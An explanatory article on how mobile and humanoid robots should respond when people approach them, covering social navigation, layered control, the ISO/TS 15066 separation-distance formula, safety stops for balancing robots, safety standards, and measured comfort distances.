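# How mobile robots should behave when a person approaches during a task

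## Why people approach a working robot, and what the robot must decide

Mobile robots carry goods, clean floors and deliver food, mostly in places that people also use, such as hospitals, airports and city streets. An *approach* happens when a person comes close enough to a working robot that its next move could affect them, or their next move could affect its task. The robot may then carry on, slow down, stop, move aside or back away. It must also show people which it is about to do and decide when to resume its task.

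A wheeled robot might be carrying a stack of bins down a corridor to a storeroom when a person comes round the corner ahead and walks towards it. The robot's sensors can measure the person's position and speed within a fraction of a second. They can't directly detect why the person has come, and the right response depends heavily on the reason.

### What the person may want

Many people who come near a robot only want to get past it. The robot should usually keep to one side and hold a steady course, slowing if the corridor is tight, rather than stop abruptly. For *Walking with Robots*, Brown, Pelikan and Broth (2026) filmed two models of cleaning robot for six hours at a large European airport. In one clip, a couple and a mother with a child were crossing a hall towards a robot. It stopped in the middle of their path, when continuing would have cleared it. All four people stopped too, unable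 to tell whether the robot was giving way or stuck, and walked round it after a few seconds. The robot then set off again into the new path of the mother and child, and the mother had to pull the child clear. Brown and colleagues chose clips that showed such problems, so this one is not evidence of how often they happen, but it suggests that robots should not treat stopping as harmless by default.

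The robot also cannot count on the person having seen it. Cheon and Shin (2026), in *Hello, I'm Delivering. Let Me Pass By*, walked alongside delivery robots in two districts of Seoul. In the busier district, people walked fast and looked straight ahead, often while talking on the phone, and they often nearly collided with the robots, which were about knee-high. Someone who comes round the corner like this won't notice a polite change of course, so the robot needs to slow down early and perhaps make a sound.

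If a person is working in the corridor, a robot that waits for them to leave could wait all morning. At the airport, cleaners swept under the benches while the robots mopped the open floor nearby. The robot should keep working at a distance and speed that don't disturb the person's work, or do another part of its own task first.

Sometimes the person needs the space the robot is occupying. One of the airport robots was sweeping in front of a closed gate without bothering anyone until a plane arrived. The robot got stuck among the passengers getting off, and a supervisor had to drive it away manually. A participant in the design study *Towards Considerate Embodied AI* (2026) recalled an "instant dislike" of a campus robot that blocked a narrow pavement and forced them onto the grass. They also pointed out that hospital aisles get narrower when work is busy and trolleys line the walls. If someone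 is pushing a bed down the corridor, a stationary robot is in the way, so it has to back up to a doorway or a wider stretch.

A person may also approach to take a bin from the robot. Siwek and Świetlicka (2026), in *When Hospital Robots Ask Staff for Help*, simulated robot deliveries from 33,079 recorded transport requests at a university hospital in Freiburg. In their model, every delivery needs someone to load the robot and someone to receive the item, and staff must also clean the robot after it carries a specimen or a set of instruments. A robot that keeps its distance from everyone can't hand anything over, so in this case it should stop within reach and hold still. But the person reaching for the load may not be the right one. Cheon and Shin saw pedestrians in Seoul casually open the food compartments of robots parked outside restaurants.

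People also come to help. In *Peek into the 'White-Box'*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2025) made a remote-controlled delivery robot appear stuck in front of obstacles in public places. In the first days, few passers-by got involved, and most walked on without paying the robot much attention. But Yu and colleagues cite earlier field studies in which pedestrians cleared obstacles from a stuck robot's path or pushed one in heavy snow. A robot that receives such help should stay put, make clear what it needs, and take as little of the helper's time as possible, since the helper may have other work. In the hospital simulation, under a dispatch rule designed to make deliveries punctual and forecast the staff support each would need, 46% of robot missions still started when no porter was idle, compared with 18% under random selection. Siwek and Świetlicka also cite Mutlu and Forlizzi's earlier finding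 that one hospital unit welcomed a robot that another unit resented, depending on the workload and the interruptions the robot caused.

Other people want to interact with the robot itself. *Co-design Accessible Public Robots* (2024) summarises field studies of a robotic rubbish bin in which people spoke to the robot to summon it, asked it to leave, held out rubbish to draw it closer, or ignored it to keep it away. A hidden human operator drove the bin and interpreted these signals, which a robot working alone would have to interpret itself. A person may also approach to stop the robot, as the airport's cleaners did when they took manual control of a machine that got too close to people. The robot must then stop and stay stopped until somebody releases it. Moving aside, though polite towards a passer-by, would here amount to evading an instruction.

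These cases can all look alike in the first second after the person appears. The robot therefore needs a first response that is safe whatever the person's reason for approaching, and a better one once it has worked out that reason.

### Three layers at three speeds

Several programs in the robot share the decision. *Physical AI* (2026) separates the task loop, which interprets instructions and selects skills, from the local control loop, which regulates motion, and from an independent protection that takes over if sensing or control fails. A robot in a corridor usually has a safety-rated stop at the bottom, a motion planner above it, and a task policy or language-model agent on top.

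In the safety-rated stop, a certified scanner watches the space around the robot and a certified controller halts the wheels if something comes too close. The documentation of Nav2, a widely used software package for robot navigation, describes a component called *Collision Monitor* that follows the same logic. Any engineer can configure it, but it has no safety certification of its own. The engineer draws zones around the robot. If more than a set number of sensor points fall inside a stop zone, the robot halts until they are gone. A slowdown zone cuts the top speed by a set percentage. An approach mode estimates the time to collision from the robot's current speed and slows the robot so that this time never drops below a chosen number of seconds. If several zones trigger at once, the monitor applies the most restrictive response. The monitor bypasses the planner and takes about 5 milliseconds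 to process a laser scan of 360 points. Because it works only on points, it can't distinguish a person from a parked trolley, and it can only slow or stop the robot in response to either.

The motion planner recomputes the robot's path many times a second. It can slow the robot early, move it towards the right-hand wall, or tuck it into a doorway. Shen, Ou and colleagues (2026), in *Motion Planning in Dynamic Environments*, distinguish reactive planners, which respond only to current sensor readings, from active ones, which predict where moving obstacles will be. Prediction helps the robot plan ahead, but it gets worse in dense crowds, and a planner that allows for its own uncertainty can become too cautious to make progress. An ordinary planner of either kind represents positions, speeds and costs, but not the fact that the person wants a bin.

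Only the task layer can use that fact. It decides whether to go on to the storeroom, pause, hand a bin over or do something else. Increasingly, it contains a language model that reads instructions and camera images and calls the robot's skills as tools. Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics ER 2, presented in July in *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026), is a current model built for this role. Such models run more slowly than the policies that control movement. *Towards Agentic Robots* (Qin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes layered systems such as Helix, in which a model running 7 to 9 times a second feeds a policy that issues movements 200 times a second, and Hi Robot, whose upper model sends a new subtask about once a second or when a user interjects.

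In Siwek and Świetlicka's simulation, people walk at 72 metres a minute and robots drive at 54, so the gap between a person and a robot approaching each other in the corridor closes by 2.1 metres every second. It closes by about a centimetre while the collision monitor processes one scan, and by two metres between one Hi Robot subtask and the next. A language model that reasons for 45 seconds would need a gap of nearly 95 metres to finish before they met, which is longer than most corridors.

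Waits of that length do occur. In *Staleness Deadlines for Motion Plans during Onboard Reasoning*, Iqbal (2026) ran a small language model, Qwen3-4B, on a computer of the kind a robot can carry, and its reasoning took from about 26 to over 90 seconds, depending on the task and the load. The simulated robot drove through a building with corridors 3 metres wide and four pedestrians walking about. The model had to interpret either a sign that closed a corridor or a delivery request given in words. Reasoning reduced the share of wrong decisions from 25% to 1% with signs and from 37% to 2% with delivery requests.

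Iqbal's remedy is to let the robot keep moving while it waits for the language model, but only until a deadline enforced by its clock. The program considers braking now, in 0.2 seconds, in 0.4 seconds and so on up to 10 seconds. For each option, it calculates the path the robot would follow if it kept to its current plan until then and braked. It widens this path to allow for control error, and surrounds each pedestrian's predicted position with a disc that is larger for predictions further ahead. The deadline is the latest braking time that keeps the widened path clear of the walls and the discs. The robot brakes at the deadline whether or not the language model has answered. With a short thinking budget on a desktop computer, this cut late arrivals on the sign task by 64% compared with a robot that stood still during every wait.

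Across 81,000 simulated missions, the robot never hit a wall or a pedestrian while it was moving. In 23% of the missions in the main round, pedestrians walked into it after it had stopped. Iqbal had programmed them never to give way, so this figure doesn't predict how often it would happen in a real corridor, where most people step around a stationary object. Stopping prevents only the harm that the robot's own motion could cause. The robot is still standing in the corridor, and its slower layers must decide what to do about that. The experiment tested the robot's reading of signs and requests, not of people, and it remains unclear how much reasoning a robot needs to work out what an approaching person wants.

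The gap in speed matters when someone approaches to stop the robot. *Physical AI* warns that a request to cancel a task is not an emergency stop. If a shouted "stop" reaches only the language model, the bins may travel a long way before the robot responds.

### From moving obstacles to people who react

The research field that studies these encounters is called *social navigation*. Francis, Pérez-D'Arpino and colleagues (2025), in *Principles and Guidelines for Evaluating Social Robot Navigation Algorithms*, define a socially navigating robot as one that acts and interacts with humans or other robots and achieves its navigation goals while modifying its behaviour so that the experience of those around it "is not degraded or is even enhanced". A robot fails this definition if it never leaves its charging dock, or if it delivers every bin on time by forcing people against the wall. The paper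 breaks the definition down into eight principles, from safety to fitting the context.

Mavrogiannis, Baldini and colleagues (2021), in *Core Challenges of Social Robot Navigation*, put the same idea as an optimisation problem. In slightly simplified notation, the robot chooses the path *τ* that minimises

*c*(*τ*) + *λ* · *s*(*τ*, *p*)

subject to hitting nothing. Here *c* is the robot's own cost, such as travel time, *s* is a social cost, such as intruding on someone's personal space, *p* stands for the predicted paths of the other people, and *λ* sets how much the social cost counts. With *λ* at zero, manners count for nothing. With *λ* very large, a few seconds of somebody's mild discomfort can outweigh the whole delivery.

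Much of the field's history concerns *p*. The museum guide robots RHINO (Bonn, 1997) and MINERVA (Washington, 1998) served thousands of tour requests with planners that treated visitors as obstacles that do not react. That was good enough to avoid collisions, but robots built this way tended to block people's paths. They also fell into the "reciprocal dance", in which robot and person dodge to the same side, correct, and dodge again. Later planners modeled uncertainty about where each person would go, but still left out how people respond to one another and to the robot. As a result, the uncertainty could grow until no path looked safe and the robot froze.

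Mavrogiannis and colleagues describe the later approach as coupled prediction and planning. In the older methods, the robot makes the forecast *p* before it chooses *τ*, whereas in the coupled methods *p* depends on *τ*. In the corridor, a robot that expects the person to walk straight down the middle whatever it does finds no room on either side and stops. If it allows for the person shifting a little once it moves to the wall, both can pass. But the robot may expect too much cooperation, and some people, like the phone users in Seoul, will offer none.

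Even a coupled planner mostly predicts how people will move on their way to somewhere else. This suits passers-by but works poorly for someone who is coming to the robot itself to take a bin, free a wheel or press the stop button.

### Training, and the right reason

Engineers can write rules for each of these cases by hand, but they increasingly train the upper layers instead. They train a *policy*, a rule that maps what a robot senses to what it does and is usually a neural network. A policy can learn from human demonstrations or by trial and error. In trial-and-error learning, called *reinforcement learning*, the robot acts, receives a number called the *reward*, and adjusts its policy to collect more reward over time. *Socially Aware Navigation for Mobile Robots* (Kabir and Mysorewala, 2025) surveys more than 100 works that apply reinforcement learning with deep neural networks to robots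 among people. For the bin robot, an engineer might give ten points for a delivery, subtract twenty for a collision, and subtract a little for each second spent too close to someone. Reward plays the same role as cost in the formula above, with the sign reversed.

Trial and error around real people would be slow and dangerous, so most of it happens in *simulation*, a computer model of the building, the robot and the people. Kabir and Mysorewala list moving from simulation to real hardware as one of the field's persistent difficulties. Simulated people do only what somebody programmed or trained them to do, so if none of them comes to collect a bin, the policy's training won't include handing one over.

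A *vision-language-action model*, or VLA, is a policy that turns camera images and an instruction in words into robot movements. Developers build one by taking a network already trained on large collections of images and text and training it further on recordings of robots at work. A recent example is Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 2.5, introduced in November (Parada, 2026). A VLA blurs the line between the task layer and the planner because one network both interprets the instruction and produces the motion, but the robot still needs a separate stop underneath.

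Engineers must work out what the robot in the corridor should do about each person who might come round the corner, and how to train it to do that for the right reason. A "reason" here means the features of the situation on which the policy's output depends. Suppose that two robots both pull over and stop as the person approaches. The first robot's policy responds to the person's need for the width of the corridor, while the second's responds only to the presence of a person, because stopping near people scored well in training. An onlooker could not tell the two apart until the person turned out to be a colleague with an hour's work to do beside the wall. The first robot would then go on to the storeroom with its bins, and the second would stand there for the hour.

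## Stopping before contact

A robot controlled by a trained policy needs an underlying stop mechanism that works regardless of how the policy interprets an approaching person, and without knowing why the person has come. One such mechanism, *speed and separation monitoring*, needs only arithmetic. The robot compares its distance from the nearest person with the distance it would need to stop in time, and slows or halts before the actual distance gets too small.

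### The separation formula

The method comes from factories. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) set it out in ISO/TS 15066, a specification for robot arms that work beside people. *Analysis of Deep-Learning Methods* (Bricher and Müller, 2025) lists the specification's three alternatives to it: an arm can stand still while a worker is in its space, be guided by hand, or touch people as long as the force and pressure stay below set limits.

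The distance the robot needs is its *protective separation distance*. *Safe physical HRI* (2019) quotes the official definition, the "shortest permissible distance between any moving hazardous part" of the robot and any person in the shared space. The specification calculates it as a sum:

*S* = *S*ₕ + *S*ᵣ + *S*ₛ + *C* + *Z*

*S*ₕ is how far the person walks before the robot has stopped. *S*ᵣ is how far the robot travels before it reacts, and *S*ₛ is its braking distance. *C* allows for an arm or other body part that gets past the sensor's boundary before the sensor responds. *Z* combines two terms that the specification lists separately, one for error in the person's measured position and one for error in the robot's.

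Suppose the person walks at speed *v*ₕ straight towards a robot driving at speed *v*. The robot reacts after *T* seconds and then brakes with a steady deceleration *a*, which takes *v*/*a* seconds. The sum becomes

*S* = *v*ₕ(*T* + *v*/*a*) + *vT* + *v*²/(2*a*) + *C* + *Z*

If the robot can't monitor the person's speed, the specification fixes *v*ₕ at 1.6 m/s, or at 2.0 m/s for distances below half a metre. ISO 13855, the standard on how far from a machine to place light curtains and other protective sensors, uses the same two speeds. Its basic formula is *S* = *KT* + *C*, where *K* is the person's speed, *T* is the machine's total stopping time and *C* is the allowance for reach. ISO/TS 15066 in effect extends this formula to a machine that is moving towards the person. The guidance is now part of ISO 10218, the main standard for industrial robots, whose second part covers their installation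 and use. Robotics and Automation News (2025) reports that the American edition of the 2025 revision incorporates ISO/TS 15066.

Suppose the bin robot has a deceleration of 2.5 m/s², a reaction time of 0.1 seconds and total allowances of 0.2 metres. At 1.0 m/s it takes 0.4 seconds to brake, so it stops after 0.5 seconds, during which the person covers 0.8 metres. The robot rolls 0.1 metres before it reacts and 0.2 metres while braking. With the allowances, it needs 1.3 metres to stop before contact. At 0.5 m/s it needs 0.78 metres.

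| Robot's speed | Person's travel | Travel before reacting | Braking distance | Allowances | Distance needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 m/s | 0.32 m | 0.03 m | 0.01 m | 0.20 m | 0.56 m |
| 0.5 m/s | 0.48 m | 0.05 m | 0.05 m | 0.20 m | 0.78 m |
| 1.0 m/s | 0.80 m | 0.10 m | 0.20 m | 0.20 m | 1.30 m |
| 1.5 m/s | 1.12 m | 0.15 m | 0.45 m | 0.20 m | 1.92 m |

The person's walking accounts for more than half of the distance in every row. The robot can't slow the person down, but by driving more slowly before they get close, it can reduce how long they keep walking before it stops.

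### What slowing early gains

A robot that has already slowed to 0.5 m/s can keep working until the person is 0.78 metres away, while one still driving at 1.0 m/s must begin stopping at 1.3 metres. If the robot and the person keep to opposite walls of a corridor, with a metre between them, a robot that holds 1.0 m/s must stop every time someone passes. At 0.7 m/s it needs 0.98 metres and can drive on. *Vision and RTLS Safety Implementation in an Experimental Human—Robot Collaboration Scenario* makes the same argument for factory arms, that slowing as a person approaches shortens the eventual stop, which helps where people are often only passing by.

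The formula can also be solved for the maximum speed at a given gap. *Safety-aware time-optimal motion planning with uncertain human state estimation* (2022) converts the required distance into a speed limit, so that a planner can choose the fastest motion allowed at the current gap. With the bin robot's figures, the limit is 0.7 m/s at a gap of one metre and 0.5 m/s at 0.78 metres. At 0.4 metres, where the higher walking speed of 2.0 m/s applies, the robot must be stationary.

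This limit should also cover people the robot can't yet see. If a corner hides everyone until they are 0.8 metres away, the robot must already have slowed to about 0.5 m/s when it reaches the corner, because even hard braking from a higher speed would be too late once a person appears.

Better tracking can reduce the distance further. In the simplest factory installation, the arm stops as soon as anyone crosses the light curtain around it. *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* (2024) describes methods that calculate everywhere the robot and the person could reach in the next few moments. With continuous measurements of the person's pose, an arm can keep operating when someone is about 0.2 metres away. A mobile robot carrying bins has more mass to stop and often a worse view of the person, so its designers shouldn't assume it can work that close.

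### Errors in the inputs

A robot moving at 1.0 m/s and a person walking towards it at 1.6 m/s close the gap by 26 centimetres every tenth of a second. Each extra tenth of a second of reaction time adds that much to the required distance, so a language model that takes seconds to respond is too slow to control stopping. How hard the robot can brake matters as much. If it is carrying a tall stack of bins that would topple at 2.5 m/s² and has to brake half as hard, the required distance at 1.0 m/s rises from 1.3 metres to 2.14.

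Engineers therefore have to use the worst delay, not the average one. Bricher and Müller studied a robot arm that used a camera and neural networks to find people, and that slowed to a speed at which contact would be tolerable instead of stopping. To measure the delay, they lit a bulb in view of the camera and timed how long the arm took to slow down, repeating the test for 300 seconds with each algorithm. The delay was longest when the bulb lit just after the camera had captured an image, because the system then had to go through most of its processing twice. Even with these delays counted, the system cut the time for a screwing task by up to 15% compared with conventional safety equipment, partly because it could distinguish people from other objects. Bricher and Müller present their work as a feasibility study, not a certified safety system.

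The inputs to a separation distance calculation are easy to get wrong. *Proximity Perception in Human-Centered Robotics* (2021) calculates a distance of 0.236 metres for a UR10e arm moving at 5 m/s, leaving out reach and the uncertainty in the person's position. It assumes the arm stops in 0.1 seconds over 5 centimetres, but an arm that brakes steadily from 5 m/s in that time travels 25 centimetres, which raises the total to about 0.44 metres. The arm in *Safe physical HRI* took 0.43 seconds to stop after a reaction time of 0.1 seconds, and the person's travel alone came to 0.85 metres.

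The assumed walking speed is reasonable for adults at work, but the bin robot travelling at 1.0 m/s would need 2 metres of clearance, rather than 1.3 metres, for a child running at 3 m/s. A robot that meets the standard in a warehouse could therefore be too fast for a hospital's public corridor.

### Robots that fall when the power goes off

All these calculations end with the robot standing still and harmless. A wheeled robot can stop this way by cutting power to its motors and letting its brakes hold it. But a two-legged robot falls over if it loses power mid-step, and the fall can injure the person the stop was meant to protect. In *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots*, Ding, Cui and colleagues (2026) use the term "fail-passive gap" for this mismatch between balancing robots and conventional safety engineering, which relies on a machine being safe once it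 has no power.

Safety engineers distinguish several kinds of stop. A category 0 stop removes power immediately. A category 1 stop brings the machine to a controlled halt and then removes power, while a category 2 stop brings it to a controlled halt but leaves the power on. A category 0 stop is unsuitable for a walking robot, which needs time and power to put its foot down and steady itself.

Ding and colleagues at Siemens built a 3 by 1.5 metre cell in which a Unitree G1 humanoid carried small cubes between two workstations. If anyone crossed a light curtain on the open side, a safety controller sent a stop command by radio. The robot's walking software then had to bring it to a balanced standstill, and the robot could not resume until someone reset the system by hand.

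The team could assess everything up to that command with established methods. Siemens's reference figure for a comparable controller is 5 × 10⁻⁹ dangerous failures per hour, or one in 200 million hours. No such figure exists for what the robot does next, because that depends on its balancing policy and an ordinary onboard computer. Ding and colleagues therefore do not claim a certified safety level for the whole stop, and they say only tentatively that it resembles category 1. They also describe a newer approach in which a neural network predicts whether a humanoid can still stop safely and intervenes before a safe stop becomes impossible. This approach provides a probability rather than the guarantee that certification requires.

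A slow stop also increases the distance required by the separation formula. Suppose a humanoid walking at 0.5 m/s needs one second to finish its step and steady itself. With the same reaction time and allowances as the bin robot, it needs about 2.3 metres of separation, nearly three times as much as the wheeled robot at that speed. If it still falls, it can hit anyone standing closer than its own height.

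### How Digit 5 responds to people

*Built for the Real World*, by the American company Agility Robotics, recounts that the company at one point connected its humanoid robot, Digit, to an external safety controller, and communication faults could then make the robot fall. Agility later put a safety computer on board and added a category 1 stop, which brings Digit to a controlled halt before the power goes off. Even then, the company kept every Digit it deployed behind physical barriers.

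On 15 September 2026, Agility unveiled Digit 5, a robot designed to work near people without barriers. According to the company's announcement, quoted by Tangermann (2026) in *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear*, the robot detects people and responds by "autonomously avoiding, stopping or assuming a seated position". Pras Velagapudi, the chief technology officer, said that the response depends on "exactly what sort of human presence is detected". That could mean the person's distance, direction or activity, but it is unclear from the statement which he meant. In Agility's promotional video, the robot drops to its knees when a person comes round a corner. Tangermann adds that it can move out of the way of someone walking towards it or stand still while they pass.

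Sitting makes engineering sense because a robot on the floor no longer has to balance, so losing power should not make it topple. But sitting down takes time, and the robot may have little of it if a person comes round a corner.

These are a company's descriptions and a scene it chose to film. To judge the design, an outsider would need measurements of how far away Digit 5 detects people, how long it takes to stop or sit, and how often it fails to. Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026), a Bloomberg report, says Agility has more than 65,000 hours of operating experience. Since earlier Digits had to work behind barriers, those hours provide little evidence about encounters with people. The report also notes that legged humanoids are less predictable and riskier near people than similar machines on wheels.

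Certification would supply some of the missing evidence. The chipmaker NVIDIA said when announcing its part in the project that it and Agility would use an inspection laboratory to check Digit's safety software and AI components "before final third-party certification". A good demonstration can't replace inspection and certification. Koetsier (2026) points out in *Humanoid Robots Are Leaving Safety Cages. Proving Actual Safety Is Harder* that a polished video shows nothing about the rare and ambiguous situations that determine whether a robot is safe.

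### Which rules apply to which robot

The standard that applies to a robot depends on where it works as well as how it is built. ISO counts a workplace as industrial if it excludes the public or restricts public access. The same bin robot can therefore come under different standards in a factory and in a hospital corridor full of visitors.

| Robot | Standard | Status in mid-2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial robot arms | ISO 10218, parts 1 and 2 | Revised in 2025 |
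| Driverless industrial trucks | ISO 3691-4 | Published |
| Other industrial mobile robots | ANSI/RIA R15.08-1 (United States) | Published in 2020 |
| Other industrial mobile robots | ISO 26058-1 | Working draft |
| Self-balancing industrial robots, including humanoids | ISO 25785-1 | Committee draft |
| Service robots, including care robots | ISO 13482 | 2014 edition published, revision in final approval |

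The American standard for industrial mobile robots, ANSI/RIA's *Industrial Mobile Robots*, dates from 2020. Its international counterpart, ISO's *Safety requirements for industrial mobile robots*, is still at an early stage. The ISO standard excludes floor-cleaning robots, so it would not have applied to the machines that stopped in front of travellers at the airport.

For humanoids, the key document is ISO 25785-1, *Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots*. It covers any industrial robot that needs active control to stay balanced and could become unstable without power, whether it has two legs, four legs or wheels. In June 2026 ISO listed it as a committee draft under consultation. *How global safety standards for humanoid robotics are being built*, by Novanta, a supplier that takes part in the working group, says the work began in July 2025 and should take three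 years, which suggests publication in about mid-2028. A second part, on installing such robots in particular applications, will follow. Agility also helps write the standard. Its engineers have relevant experience, but the company has a commercial interest in what the standard will require.

ISO 13482 covers care robots. ISO is about to replace the 2014 edition with *Safety requirements for service robots*, which extends to service robots in homes and businesses and addresses physical contact between people and robots. In IEEE Spectrum's *Home robot safety is all about relationships* (2026), the policy researcher Jae-Seong Lee argues that the new edition still falls short for domestic robots because it deals with identifying hazards and assessing risks but sets no limits and proposes no test methods for the complexities of people and robots working together.

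Companies can choose whether to follow ISO standards, but they must follow the law. In the European Union, the Machinery Regulation (2023/1230) replaces the Machinery Directive on 20 January 2027. Le Fil Robotique's *Robots humanoïdes* (2026) explains that changes to the timetable of the EU's AI Act do not postpone this date. It also cites a guide that reviewed five ISO texts meant to govern the safety of humanoids and legged mobile robots and found that none had been published. Manufacturers may therefore have to show that a humanoid meets the new law before they have a finished standard to follow.

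The first international standard for legged robots, which appeared in 2026, covers performance on stairs, slopes and obstacles, as Jin (2026) reports in *Первый в мире стандарт для шагающих роботов*. A robot could perform well on all three and still stop badly in front of a person.

China's first six national standards for humanoids take effect on 1 April 2027. They include a recommended top speed of 0.5 m/s near people, which *从“各说各话”到“同尺可比”* (2026), an article in Beijing's main city newspaper, 北京日报, compares to half an adult's strolling pace. The article calls the figure a recommendation in one sentence and a safety "red line" in the next, so it is unclear whether the limit is binding. The standards also require a humanoid to walk stably at 1 m/s or more on flat ground without a load, so a robot that only just qualifies would have to halve its top speed near people to stay within the limit.

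The speed limit is simple to check, but it fixes only one input to the separation formula. At 0.5 m/s, the bin robot needs 0.78 metres of separation, while the humanoid that takes a second to stop needs 2.3 metres. A speed limit therefore needs to be paired with a rule about stopping time or distance. Xinhua's *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots* (2026) reports that a draft plan from China's industry ministry calls for at least 100 humanoid standards by 2028, including ones for safety and ethics, which may leave room for such a rule.

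### What a certified stop leaves open

A robot may need much more distance to keep people comfortable than to avoid hitting them. Suppose the bin robot is driving at 1.0 m/s and begins its stop when a person walking toward it at 1.6 m/s is exactly 1.3 metres away. If the person keeps walking, the two are 20 centimetres apart when the wheels stop, and that gap is only the allowance for reach and sensor error. If the person walks at 1.2 m/s, the pace in the Freiburg hospital simulation, the gap is 40 centimetres. The robot has met the formula in both cases, but many people would find the encounter unpleasant.

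*Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviewed 121 studies and found that most dealt with physical safety, and fewer with standards or with social and ethical questions. The work on social and ethical questions indicates that safety also depends on users' trust and on how safe they feel. *The Future of Humanoid Standards* (Prather) lists emotional influence and untrained users among the risks that existing standards overlook. Someone who has never encountered the robot doesn't know its braking distance, and may jump aside even when it isn't going to hit them.

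The formula also doesn't cover courtesy. The robot can comply by driving at the highest permitted speed until the last moment and then braking hard, or by slowing well in advance and keeping to the wall. It can comply even if it makes everyone in the corridor wait for it. The formula doesn't determine who should go first, or whether the robot should signal what it is about to do with a light or sound.

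The largest omission in the separation distance formula is obstruction. The formula applies only to moving hazardous parts, so a stopped robot may be at any distance from a person. A robot standing across a doorway therefore satisfies it, even while blocking a hospital bed. To clear the doorway, the robot would have to start moving again with people close by. At a gap of 0.6 metres, the formula would let it back away at roughly 0.3 m/s, but it could do so only if its planner detects that it is in the way and its sensors cover the space behind it.

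## How much distance people want from a robot

Under the separation formula, the bin robot can stop 20 centimetres from a person. To find out how much more room people would like, researchers use *proxemics*, the study of the distances people keep from one another and, more recently, from robots.

### Hall's zones

The American anthropologist Edward Hall founded the study of personal space in the 1960s. He used observations and interviews to describe the space around a person as four concentric zones, each suited to a different kind of contact (Neggers, Cuijpers and colleagues, 2021, *Determining Shape and Size of Personal Space of a Human*).

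| Zone | Distance | Typical use |
|---|---|---|
| Intimate | Up to 0.45 m | Embracing, whispering |
| Personal | 0.45 to 1.2 m | Talking with friends, within reach of a touch |
| Social | 1.2 to 3.6 m | Formal business, talking with people who are not friends |
| Public | Beyond 3.6 m | Public speaking |

Hall worked in feet and inches, so the metric boundaries of his zones look more exact than they are. Krenn, Gross and colleagues (2021), in *A proxemics game between festival visitors and an industrial robot*, advise reading them as guidelines, and Hall accepted that they vary between cultures and individuals. They also don't fit every ordinary encounter. According to *Preferred Distance in Human–Drone Interaction*, someone asking a stranger for directions usually stands about a metre away, which in Hall's scheme is a distance for friends. The zones also describe people who are interacting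 rather than merely passing each other.

### Measured distances

The most direct test is to send a robot towards someone and let them stop it. In *CALM*, Gao, Zhu and Zhuang (2026) had a humanoid 1.18 metres tall walk at 0.4 m/s towards 41 seated people, who each clicked a mouse when it reached the edge of what felt comfortable. With its arms at its sides, the robot came to rest 62 to 66 centimetres away on average, measured from its centre to the centre of the chair. That falls in Hall's personal zone. But stopping at the average distance would be too close for many people. To respect the choices of 80% of the participants, the robot would have had to stop 88 centimetres away.

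In other studies, people approached the robot. Lehmann, Rojik and Hoffmann (2020), in *Should a small robot have a small personal space?*, put a 58-centimetre robot on a platform near eye level, and 40 participants stopped 48 centimetres from it on average. They approached to read instructions on its chest, so they may have chosen that distance for reading as much as for social comfort. Moujahid, Robb and colleagues (2023), in *Come Closer*, tracked 120 visitors near a talking robot receptionist. Those who spoke to it came within 0.88 metres on average, while those who took no interest kept 1.79 metres away. At a festival in Linz, Krenn and colleagues told volunteers to stay at least an arm's length from an industrial robot, but the volunteers came closer, and some put their faces right up to the camera on its arm.

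Earlier results vary just as widely. Krenn and colleagues cite an experiment by Walters and colleagues in which 60% of participants stayed as far from the robot as people stay from each other, while 40% went so close that a human would have found it intimate or threatening. Walters's team suggested that the second group didn't see the robot as a social being, in which case Hall's zones would not apply to them. At the other extreme, older people in a study by Torta and colleagues stopped a small humanoid robot 1.6 to 1.8 metres away.

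Leichtmann and Nitsch's 2020 meta-analysis of 27 studies mostly documented how the studies disagreed. According to *Assessing pedestrian responses to autonomous and personal mobility robots* (Wojcikiewicz, Billard and Paez-Granados, 2026), it found only small or inconsistent effects of gender, the robot's broad type of appearance, and whether the person or the robot approached. The studies also reported their results unevenly, so Leichtmann and Nitsch had to obtain some values by email or estimate them from published figures (dataset record for *Data for: How much distance do humans keep towards robots?*, 2020).

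People accept much smaller gaps when passing a robot. Jafari, Nguyen and Liu (2026), in *Empirical Prediction of Pedestrian Comfort in Mobile Robot–Pedestrian Encounters*, cite an early hallway experiment by Pacchierotti and colleagues that tried side gaps of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 metres. People liked the widest best, so the experiment could not show whether an even wider gap would be better. Neggers, Cuijpers and colleagues (2022), in *The effect of robot speed on comfortable passing distances*, tested a wider range by having 32 people walk down a corridor past a slow humanoid at nine distances, from 50 to 130 centimetres between centres. Comfort rose from 4.1 out of 7 at the closest distance to nearly 6.7 at 110 centimetres, but beyond 90 centimetres each further increase in distance made no reliable difference.

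If a rating of 6 is good enough, a threshold Neggers and colleagues admit is arbitrary, the robot can pass at 80 centimetres. That leaves about 36 centimetres between its side and the person's. This gap falls within Hall's intimate distance, but people were content with it when the robot was only passing by. The separation formula would require the bin robot to stand still at that gap, so it can be a stricter limit than comfort.

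### What changes the distance

The effect of speed has the broadest support, because it appears both in laboratories and on the street. Wojcikiewicz and colleagues analysed recordings of robots among thousands of pedestrians in Europe, North America and Asia. Where the robots typically moved at 1.5 m/s, pedestrians in sparse crowds left them up to 23 centimetres more room than they left each other. In dense crowds, where pedestrians had less freedom to choose, the difference was only 5 centimetres. In recordings from Lausanne with light or moderate crowds, the room pedestrians left robots grew by about 40 centimetres for each extra metre per second of robot speed. At that rate, slowing the bin robot from 1.0 to 0.5 m/s would reduce the room people take by about 20 centimetres.

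In a second experiment by Neggers and colleagues, with 21 usable participants, comfort fell as a passing robot's speed rose from 0.8 to 1.7 m/s. The slowest speed, 0.35 m/s, didn't fit this trend, perhaps because people had to wait for the robot to finish its run. Jafari and colleagues drove a robot towards 32 volunteers, whose average comfort was 4.0 out of 5 at 1.4 m/s and 3.6 at 2.8 m/s. The projected time to collision, which combines distance and closing speed, tracked comfort somewhat better than distance alone. Neither measure tracked it closely, and the analysis counted 158 trials from those 32 people, so the ranking is tentative. It does make sense, though, because a metre of space feels different when the robot will cross it in half a second.

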